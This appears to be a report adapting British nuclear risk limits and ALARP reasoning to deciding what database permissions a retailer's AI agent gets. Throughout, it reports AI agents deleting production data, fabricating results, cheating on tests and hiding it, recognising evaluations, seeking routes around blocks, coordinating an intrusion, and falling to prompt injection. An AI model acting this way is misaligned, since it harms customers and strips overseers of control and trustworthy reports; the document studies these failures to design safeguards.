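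| Radiation accident killing 100 or more people, from one nuclear site (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

HSE took most of its figures from risks that people in Britain were already running. About 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and a few small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home. The figure for 50 deaths came from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from those plants just tolerable after safety improvements.

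HSE concedes that the upper limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction, one of the more dangerous industries, was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that provide adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

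A pharmacy whose agent edits patients' allergy records could use these numbers directly, because a wrong record could kill. If the pharmacy has 50,000 patients, the agent could cause five deaths a year at the upper limit for the public, or one every twenty years at the lower limit. Nobody would let a pharmacy run software that killed five patients a year, so the upper limit on each person's risk is far too generous here without a limit on total deaths as well.

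### Turning a risk into a dose

An inspector can't observe a one-in-a-million risk, so ONR converts it into a radiation dose, which people can measure or calculate. Doses are in sieverts, a unit that allows for how harmful different kinds of radiation are to different parts of the body. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) assumes that each sievert adds 5% to a member of the public's risk of death. The calculation divides the yearly risk by the risk per sievert:

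0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts a year, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

That became ONR's objective for the dose a nuclear site gives to anyone living nearby. The same calculation can convert a dose into a risk. At 5% per sievert, the legal limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year, carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is half HSE's upper limit.

ONR hasn't always set its dose objectives at the broadly acceptable level of risk, one in a million. For workers it assumes a risk of 4% per sievert, so that level corresponds to 0.025 millisieverts. ONR considered this far below what was practicable for people who work with radiation every day, and set the objective at 1 millisievert, where the risk is forty times higher.

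In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed raising the public figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. At 5% per sievert, the new figure corresponds to a risk of 1 in 200,000. ONR based it on likely doses around nuclear sites and the accuracy of dose measurements, and its draft still gives one in a million as the general boundary. It also proposed renaming the objective a "regulatory focus level", to make clear that inspectors use the number to decide where to look and that it is not a target for operators. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

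### Limits for frontier AI models

AI companies also struggle to estimate the risk from their most advanced models, known as frontier models, so they need something easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit. A risk threshold caps the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by ruling out a model that raises the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set amount. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards.

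Risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they address the harm itself and make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. But in 2024 Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a decision, and warned that a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the latter. They listed ALARP as another way of deciding which risks to accept, and cited Britain's nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as examples of risk thresholds. The British scheme uses both, applying ALARP to risks between the two limits.

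The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide where to set "systemic risk tiers" for the large-scale dangers of their most advanced models. The tiers must be measurable and defined by model capabilities, and companies may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

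The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the loss of a retailer's customer database would fall far below the threshold.

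These schemes apply to models, so they don't cover which permissions a company should give an agent. They also lack a clear equivalent of the British middle band. But the retailer could borrow their method of turning a risk limit into something it can check. Suppose correcting a wrong address costs £20 in staff time and redelivery, and the retailer is willing to lose at most £10,000 in one incident. The agent could then change up to 500 addresses (£10,000 ÷ £20) before a person has to review a sample.

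This resembles ONR's calculation, but the 500 limits only the size of an accident, whereas ONR's dose figure also reflects how likely a death is. Limiting only the size is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the likelihood. HSE accepts that under uncertainty a regulator may need to focus more on a hazard's consequences than on its probability.

### What to count

The official limits are measured in deaths, but most grants to the retailer's agent can't kill anyone. Money is a fairly good substitute measure for refunds and repair work, but a poor one for a leaked address, which might cost the company nothing yet put a customer in danger from a violent former partner. The retailer would therefore need to consider at least the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo the harm, as well as the money.

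HSE had a similar difficulty with nuclear accidents. Ideally, it would have added up the deaths, financial losses and political disruption from every possible accident, weighting each by its probability, but it could not do this in practice. Instead, it chose one large accident as a reference point and compared its likelihood with that of other disasters, such as a flood overtopping the Thames Barrier. The retailer could choose a reference accident too, perhaps the overwriting of every customer's address on a busy afternoon. It could then ask whether a proposed grant would make something that bad possible, and how that risk compares with those it already runs from its own database administrators.

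Loss of human control is harder to put on a scale. An agent that can delete its own logs, change its own permissions or erase the backups may do no damage for a year, but the company would be much less able to notice or repair any damage it did. It is probably best to treat those powers as unacceptable without estimating how likely they are to lead to harm. HSE's scheme allows for this, because HSE recognises that society may refuse some hazards whose consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

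Deliberate attacks are another reason not to rely on numbers alone. ONR doesn't use the tolerability framework for nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences and can't be given a failure rate as a pump can. Its inspectors consider the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and the harm an attack could do. Prompt injection also comes from an adversary, so the retailer would do better to assess what an attacker could do with the agent's permissions than to guess how often someone will attack.

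### Per action, per agent or per year

The unit used to measure risk can move a grant from one band to another. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 corrections a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out the whole address column. Per action, that risk sounds broadly acceptable. Over a year of 730,000 corrections, the chance of at least one accident is about 52%. If ten agents each do this much work and their errors are independent, the chance is over 99.9%.

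They probably wouldn't be independent, because ten agents running on the same model share its faults. That makes the 99.9% too high, but it also means several databases could fail on the same day. Backup equipment has the same problem. HSE pointed out that identical spare components don't protect against a design fault, and that even programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes.

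In 1988, HSE proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant instead, partly because the government would decide on new stations one at a time and nobody knew what future designs would be like. A limit per plant is easier to apply, but the total risk grows with every new plant. The argument for a fleet-wide limit is much stronger for agents, since a company can start another hundred copies in an afternoon.

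The retailer could set a yearly limit for all its agents together and allow each grant only a fraction of it. ONR does something like this for the public around nuclear sites, where any single sequence of faults may use only a tenth of the whole facility's limit. This would also stop a team from splitting one dangerous permission into ten requests that each look harmless.

The company also has to decide whose risk to count. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where averaging the deaths over the whole population would be meaningless because most people never hang-glide. Similarly, the retailer may have a million customers, but its agent mostly opens the files of people who have reported a problem. Their risk is the relevant one, and an average over all customers would understate it.

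### Who sets the limits

HSE based its 1988 document on the principle that experts should advise, but that the people who bear the risk should share in the final judgement. It left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits and risks of nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators are the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for AI.

No regulator has set limits for the retailer's database. If the operations team sets them, it will be judging its own request, and it gains from the shorter queue while customers bear most of the risk. A board or risk committee would be better placed to set them, though it works for the same company. The retailer could also ask some customers how much risk they would tolerate, or at least publish its limits. HSE sets a stricter limit on risk to the public than on risk to workers, which suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a company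 should tolerate less risk to its customers than to its own budget.

### Sorting the database agent's permissions

Suppose the retailer's board adopts the following bands, none of which depends on an estimate of probability:

- **Unacceptable:** one mistake or attack could destroy or expose most of the customer records and the company couldn't put it right within a day, or the agent can alter its own permissions, logs or backups.
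- **Broadly acceptable:** the worst plausible mistake affects a handful of customers, and staff can put it right within an hour.
- **Tolerable if ALARP:** everything in between.

| Grant | Band | Judgement behind the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Read one record at a time, with no way to send data out | Broadly acceptable | That putting one customer's details in another's case notes is a small harm |
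| Write, with a person approving each change | Tolerable if ALARP | That the person really reads the changes |
| Write without approval, to the address field only, up to 500 records between checks | Tolerable if ALARP | That £10,000 is a loss the company can live with, and that the check finds the errors |
| Unrestricted write without approval | Unacceptable, or just inside the tolerable band | That the backups work and the agent can't reach them |

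Read access is the easiest permission to place in a band, but also the easiest to misplace, because its risk depends on the agent's other permissions. Unlimited reading combined with email belongs in the top band, because the retailer could never undo a leak of its whole customer list. A strict limit on how many records the agent can open would move the combination to a lower band. The retailer therefore has to assess the agent's permissions together, and reassess the existing ones whenever it adds a new one.

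Approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks at 2,000 corrections a day, because one person working eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. That may be enough time to spot a phone number in the address field, but probably not to notice that the agent has merged two customers with the same name. If the reviewer starts approving everything, the grant is effectively unrestricted write, and the retailer should place it in the same band.

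Unrestricted write access is the hardest case. If the retailer keeps hourly backups in a separate system and has practised restoring them, it could recover from an overwritten table the same day and would lose at most an hour of new orders. That would put the grant just inside the top of the tolerable band, where HSE expects the duty holder to make a considerable effort even for a small further reduction in risk. Without a tested backup, the same permission is unacceptable. If the last successful test was eighteen months ago, two sensible boards could disagree about whether the backup still counts as tested.

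A team may also ask for unrestricted access for a single night, for example to move the records to a new system. Averaging the risk over a year would make it look negligible. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), still a draft when ONR consulted on it, covers the equivalent problem at nuclear sites. It allows periods of higher risk if the operator justifies them, but the justification can't rest on averaging or short duration alone. The operator should have controls for the period itself, including a way to reverse the situation if something goes wrong. Inspectors should also be wary of operators who keep extending the period because the work isn't finished. For the retailer, that would mean a fresh backup, someone watching, and a permission that expires automatically in the morning.

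## Estimating the risk that a grant adds

The retailer could sort its agent's permissions into tolerability bands without knowing how likely any accident was. But to judge whether a safeguard costs grossly more than it is worth, the company has to know roughly how much risk the safeguard removes, which means estimating the risk with and without it.

The estimate should cover only the risk that the grant adds. The staff who make the corrections today also mistype addresses, so write access might add few small errors, or even reduce them. The command that overwrites every address would be a new risk. The retailer should estimate the two separately, because a combined error rate would mostly reflect the small mistakes.

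Engineers usually estimate risk from failure records, fault trees and tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that people still rarely apply these methods to the most advanced AI models, although a few researchers have adapted techniques from nuclear power and aviation.

### Failure records

If 40 pumps of the same type run for 5,000 hours each and two of them fail, the failure rate is one per 100,000 hours. The calculation requires both the number of failures and the hours of operation. There are now plenty of agent failures to count, but hardly anyone knows how much work the agents did without failing.

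The best-known failure happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software. A coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In a post cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Replit's chief executive wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. Gradient Flow's *Rogue AI Agents & Productivity Paradoxes* describes what seems to be the same incident, without naming the company. More than 2,400 business profiles disappeared, and the agent then made up data and gave false information about its testing.

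The Replit case gives the retailer a realistic estimate of how much damage an accident could do. It also shows that an agent can ignore an instruction that withholding a permission would have enforced. But the retailer can't use it to estimate how likely an accident is, because the one deletion could have come from a thousand sessions or a hundred million.

Larger collections have the same gap. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records of agent-related events made public since 2022. In 92 of them something went wrong without any attacker, and in 87 of those it did real harm. Among the records where a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for systems that needed a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that approval removes most of the risk,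 because they don't know how many systems of each type were in use, and only two of the records on approval-gated systems describe a real-world attack or a spontaneous failure. They also left tool privileges and financial losses, the two details the retailer most needs, out of their main analysis because too few sources reported them.

Other counts vary widely with what the collector includes. The security company Adversa AI found nine public cases over fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified reports from users, of which an AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and 121 as severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR can't rule out much worse cases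 that companies missed or kept quiet. It wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These collections are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and found that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks, not from misuse. Kumar and colleagues found that every case in a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents involves an attacker. A retailer that relied on those tests would miss the kind of failure that happened at Replit.

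### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

Suppose the accident is that the retailer loses its address column and can't restore it the same day. That takes a sweeping command, a cap on changes that fails to stop it, and a backup that fails to restore. The retailer guesses that the agent would issue one such command a year by mistake and one because of an attacker's hidden instructions, which makes two. It also guesses that the cap fails one time in 50 and the backup one time in 20:

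2 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years.

Without the cap, the estimate is 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years. The cap therefore prevents 0.098 accidents a year, which is the kind of figure needed for the gross disproportion test.

All of these inputs are invented, and the retailer could easily measure only the backup's failure rate, by practising restores. The multiplication also assumes that the cap and the backup fail independently. Suppose the agent's login lets it switch off the cap and reach the backups, and that it does both with one in every 100 sweeping commands. This adds 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 accidents a year, ten times the original total. Separating the logins would then reduce the risk far more than perfecting the cap, and the retailer can learn this from the tree even if its guesses are several times too high or too low.

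### What a run of clean tests shows

Testing is the most direct way to replace a guess. Suppose each run of the agent has the same chance *p* of a harmful act, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

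For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts a year at that rate, in 730,000 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7,300 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 730 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 73 |
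| 2,190,000 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 |

It takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate of harmful acts is below 1 in 10,000. At 2,000 corrections a day, the agent would finish those in 15 days. But at that pace, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 73 harmful acts a year, which may be fine for wrong postcodes but is far too many for wiped tables. To show that a disaster happens less than once a year, the retailer needs three years' worth of clean work, and to show less than once a century it needs 300 years' worth. The retailer could run the trials faster on a copy of the database. If one run goes wrong, the upper bound on the rate after *n* runs rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs.

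The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the test results, and the true rate may be far lower. If the retailer uses the bound as its estimate in an ALARP calculation, it will overstate the benefit of most safeguards and buy more of them. This errs on the side of caution and gives the retailer a financial reason to test more.

### When the bound stops being valid

The test runs must resemble the work the agent will do. Running 25 test cases 1,200 times each gives 30,000 runs, but they mostly show how the agent handles those 25 cases. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, notes that the inputs a model receives in use may differ substantially from those in training and testing, and may cause unexpected failures. For example, an agent could pass every test on February's complaints and then receive its first batch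 of foreign addresses during the Christmas rush.

Strictly speaking, an update to the model resets *n* to zero. In one recent set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Tests on the old model couldn't have predicted this improvement. The retailer can ask its supplier to keep the model fixed, and can rerun the tests before accepting a new one.

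Attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause harm, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs hardly applies to attacks. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people tried to make agents built on 22 models misbehave. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts worked, or 1 in 29. At that rate, an attacker needs about 20 attempts for an even chance of success. In a wider Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model worked, so an even chance would take about 230 attempts. Submitting a complaint form is free, and an attacker can reuse a message that works.

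Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers. A model that can recognise a test could also behave better during the test than in real use, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the difference.

A run that looks clean may include a harmful act that the checker missed. NIST, the American standards institute, cautions that its figures on cheating in AI tests cover only the cheating its review tool detected. If the retailer's checks catch half of all harmful acts, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the AI Security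 Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using.

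These results help the retailer choose a model, which is itself a safeguard under ALARP. Switching from the worst model to the best would cut cheating in these scenarios by a factor of nearly 80, perhaps for a small difference in price. But they don't provide a failure rate for correcting addresses. Much of the cheating would do the retailer little harm, and the sample is small, so Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Faisal notes that the ranking changes for prompt injection, which Google's newest models were among the best at resisting.

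An ALARP calculation also requires an estimate of how much risk each safeguard removes, and few studies measure that. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5%. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, so any company that can cut cheating by three-quarters with one should use it. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which could be more dangerous. The retailer would therefore have to measure the effect on its own model. Earlier similar audits found cheating in 0.3% of runs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Some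 of the gap between these rates and Kouremetis's comes from different models and tasks, but some probably comes from how hard the auditors looked.

Two studies from 2026 looked at ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, an AI research lab, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Unlike the incident collections, this study gives the total number of sessions, so it can be used to calculate a rate. But that rate is per session, not per correction, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks.

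Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and counted a failure when the developer objected to something the agent did. That method misses every error the developer didn't notice. The overall failure rate fell over time, but a growing share of the failures involved agents breaking rules or reporting inaccurately. An old failure rate therefore probably overstates how often today's agents fail. A company that relies on written rules and the agent's own reports may also be poorly protected against these kinds of failure.

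### Permissions in combination

Adding up the risks of individual permissions can give the wrong answer even when each estimate is right, because some permissions are more dangerous together than apart. If an agent can read customer records, send email and read complaint forms, anyone who can fill in a form could use the three permissions together to steal the customer list, even though each looks manageable alone. Data theft through an agent usually requires untrusted input such as these forms, because a thief has no easy way to give instructions to an agent that never reads text from outsiders.

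Kumar and colleagues describe a real product with this weakness. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Nobody documented any harm to customers. The demonstration is enough to include the attack in a fault tree, but it doesn't show how often anyone would try it.

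To estimate the risk that email adds, the retailer has to compare the agent's whole set of permissions with email and without it.

With ten permissions, each either granted or refused, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets, and an eleventh would double that. Testing all 1,024 at 30,000 runs each would take nearly 31 million runs. A company with one agent needs to test only the set it has and the set it is considering. But if a company publishes a list of approved permissions and lets each team choose from it, nobody will have tested most of the sets the teams choose. Such a company could ban the combinations it knows to be dangerous, such as the three that allow data theft, and test the 45 pairs.

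Splitting permissions between agents doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If one agent reads customer records and writes notes that a second agent turns into emails, an attacker may be able to use the two as if they were a single agent with both permissions. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that several models that each fall below a threshold for catastrophic risk might exceed it together.

### A thousand agents

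A risk that one shop could ignore can be serious for the supplier of its agent. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent and each faces the same small yearly chance of a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one shop has one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000:

| Yearly risk per agent | Expected accidents a year among 1,000 agents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% |
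| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

At a rate of 1 accident per 1,000 agent-years, a shop would probably never see one, while the supplier should expect about one a year. The supplier can also measure the rate much more accurately, because its customers' agents complete 1,000 agent-years of work each year.

Copies of one model share its faults, and they often receive the same update on the same day. Reliability engineers allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures has a common cause. Suppose that share is a tenth, and that a common cause makes every copy fail at once. For 1,000 agents, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of accidents is still one a year, and the chance of having any is slightly lower than if failures were independent, at 59%. But there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 1,000 databases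 fail together. If failures were independent, the chance of even ten accidents in the same year would be about 1 in 9 million.

An ALARP calculation based on average losses would treat the two cases as equal, even though a supplier's engineers can recover one database in an afternoon but can't recover a thousand. This is partly why there are tolerability limits on large accidents. A supplier can reduce the common share by updating a few customers at a time. Using two different models would help less than it seems, because *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others.

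Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so they had a common reason to look for ways to cheat. Together, they achieved things they couldn't have managed alone.

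METR's findings show that testing one agent in isolation can miss a serious failure of the group. A retailer can't derive a yearly probability from them, because they describe one event in an unusual test. METR also had an incomplete record of the agents' activity, and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives firmer numbers from 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At the 2% rate, about five agents in such a network would cheat, but if every agent had a cheating neighbour, about 113 would. Cheating on a test is much less serious than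 deleting a database, so these rates don't transfer to the retailer, but they suggest that stopping agents from reading each other's rejected work would be an easy precaution.

### What the retailer can measure itself

The retailer already has better evidence than any of these studies, because its agent drafts corrections for people to check, and each draft is a trial on real work with the company's data. Suppose the team checks 2,000 drafts a day for 30 days and finds that 120 of the 60,000 are wrong, each affecting one customer. That is 1 in 500, or 1,460 wrong corrections a year. If 300 a year already get past the staff, write access without approval would add about 1,160 a year. This estimate is probably good enough to use, although reviewers in a hurry will have missed some errors.

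The same 60,000 drafts are much less informative about sweeping commands. None occurred, so the upper bound on the rate is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000, which would allow about 36 a year. The real number is almost certainly far lower, but another month without one would only halve the bound. We also can't tell from the drafts what the agent would do with a permission it hasn't had yet.

The cap of 500 records between checks limits the size of such an accident, however likely it is, and the company can test the cap by trying to exceed it. The benefit of a written instruction or a second AI reviewer is harder to establish because it depends on the model's behaviour, and the company would have to measure it again after every update.

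## Established good practice as the starting point

The retailer may not need most of these estimates. HSE settles the great majority of ALARP cases by looking at existing good practice. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, advises that most cases need no cost-benefit analysis. The duty holder first adopts relevant good practice, meaning the established controls for that kind of hazard. It then asks what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it.

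Starting from established good practice saves work because other people have already weighed the risks against the costs. If a practice fully meets the ALARP standard, HSE doesn't expect each firm to repeat that comparison, although the legal duty remains. Some hazards have no established good practice, or have one that covers only part of the risk.

### What makes a practice good and relevant

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. The guidance dates from 2003, and HSE has been reviewing it. ONR explains each word of the phrase "relevant good practice". A "practice" can be a piece of equipment, a training schedule or a method of analysis. "Good" means good enough to make the risk ALARP, which may be well short of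 the best available. "Relevant" means that the practice suits the circumstances, so a rule for agents that draft marketing copy may not suit one that edits a live database.

No statute requires firms to follow relevant good practice. A firm can choose another method, but HSE will want assurance that the risk is no greater than good practice would have left. Some sources also carry more authority than others. ONR ranks them by the weight they would probably have in court:

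1. Approved codes of practice, which have a special legal status. A court will find a firm that ignored one at fault unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way.
2. Guidance published by the safety regulator.
3. Other written sources, such as guidance from other government departments, standards bodies and industry associations.
4. Unwritten but well-established practice in an industry.

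There seems to be no approved code for AI agents, and HSE is still preparing its guidance on AI. Advice from the national cyber agencies would come third on this list, along with anything from NIST. An AI company's instructions for its own product have no obvious place on the list unless the rest of the industry adopts them.

In September 2026, ONR published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, amid complaints that good practice only ever gets stricter. In its announcement, reprinted with an article by Wangmo (2026), *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, ONR stresses that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept and not a legal requirement. The policy lists the sources that inspectors may consider, including some from outside the nuclear industry. Allowing outside sources would help with AI agents, since a company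 could borrow practices from database administration or banking where nobody has yet written a rule for AI.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers prefer controls that don't depend on people behaving well. The usual order is to eliminate the hazard, substitute something less dangerous, add an engineered barrier, and only then rely on administrative controls such as procedures and training. HSE recognises a practice as good only if it uses elimination and engineering as much as possible and minimises the need for procedures. The same order works for an agent's permissions.

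| Control | In a factory | For the database agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop using a flammable solvent | Withhold write access and let the agent go on drafting | No other tool reaches the same records |
| Substitute | Use a less flammable one | Provide a tool that can change one address at a time, in place of a general database login | The tool has no serious bugs |
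| Engineer | Enclose the process | Isolate the agent, cap its changes and keep the old values where it can't reach them | The cap and the undo work, which the company can test |
| Administer | Train staff and put up warnings | Have a person approve each change | The person pays attention |

Withholding a permission eliminates the hazard only if the agent has no other route to the records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when a user refuses a request. An agent that lacks write access but can run scripts might find a database password in an old file and use it to change the records. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

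Isolation is more reliable but takes upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Making actions reversible often takes less work. The retailer could save each field's old value before the agent changes it and restore any address within minutes. It could not recall an email or a leaked customer list, so reversibility is a good reason to let the agent edit records before letting it send messages.

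Written instructions to the agent are also administrative controls, because they work only if the agent follows them. A second AI model that reviews each action is harder to classify. It resembles an engineered control because boredom doesn't affect it, but unlike a fixed cap of 500 records, it depends on judgment that can be wrong.

### How attentively people approve requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs many commands, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats this as a sign of careless clicking, though most of the commands are probably harmless. The same article reports better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the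 testers refused it.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The retailer's reviewer has about 14 seconds for each correction and would reach the fiftieth in about 12 minutes. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

Anthropic was making a case for its own product, auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so they probably cared less than someone looking after a live database would. Even so, staff who were three times as careful would still miss more than half. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped to only 89.6%, because they caught just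 six that it allowed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly choose their own mode, so some of this gap may come from differences in the users or their work.

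Studies from outside Anthropic support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

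Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with all code. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission request.

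Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that the retailer should ask its staff to approve fewer, larger decisions and show them the effects of each. A single request to change the postcodes of 312 customers in one street, with a few examples, is easier to judge than 312 database commands.

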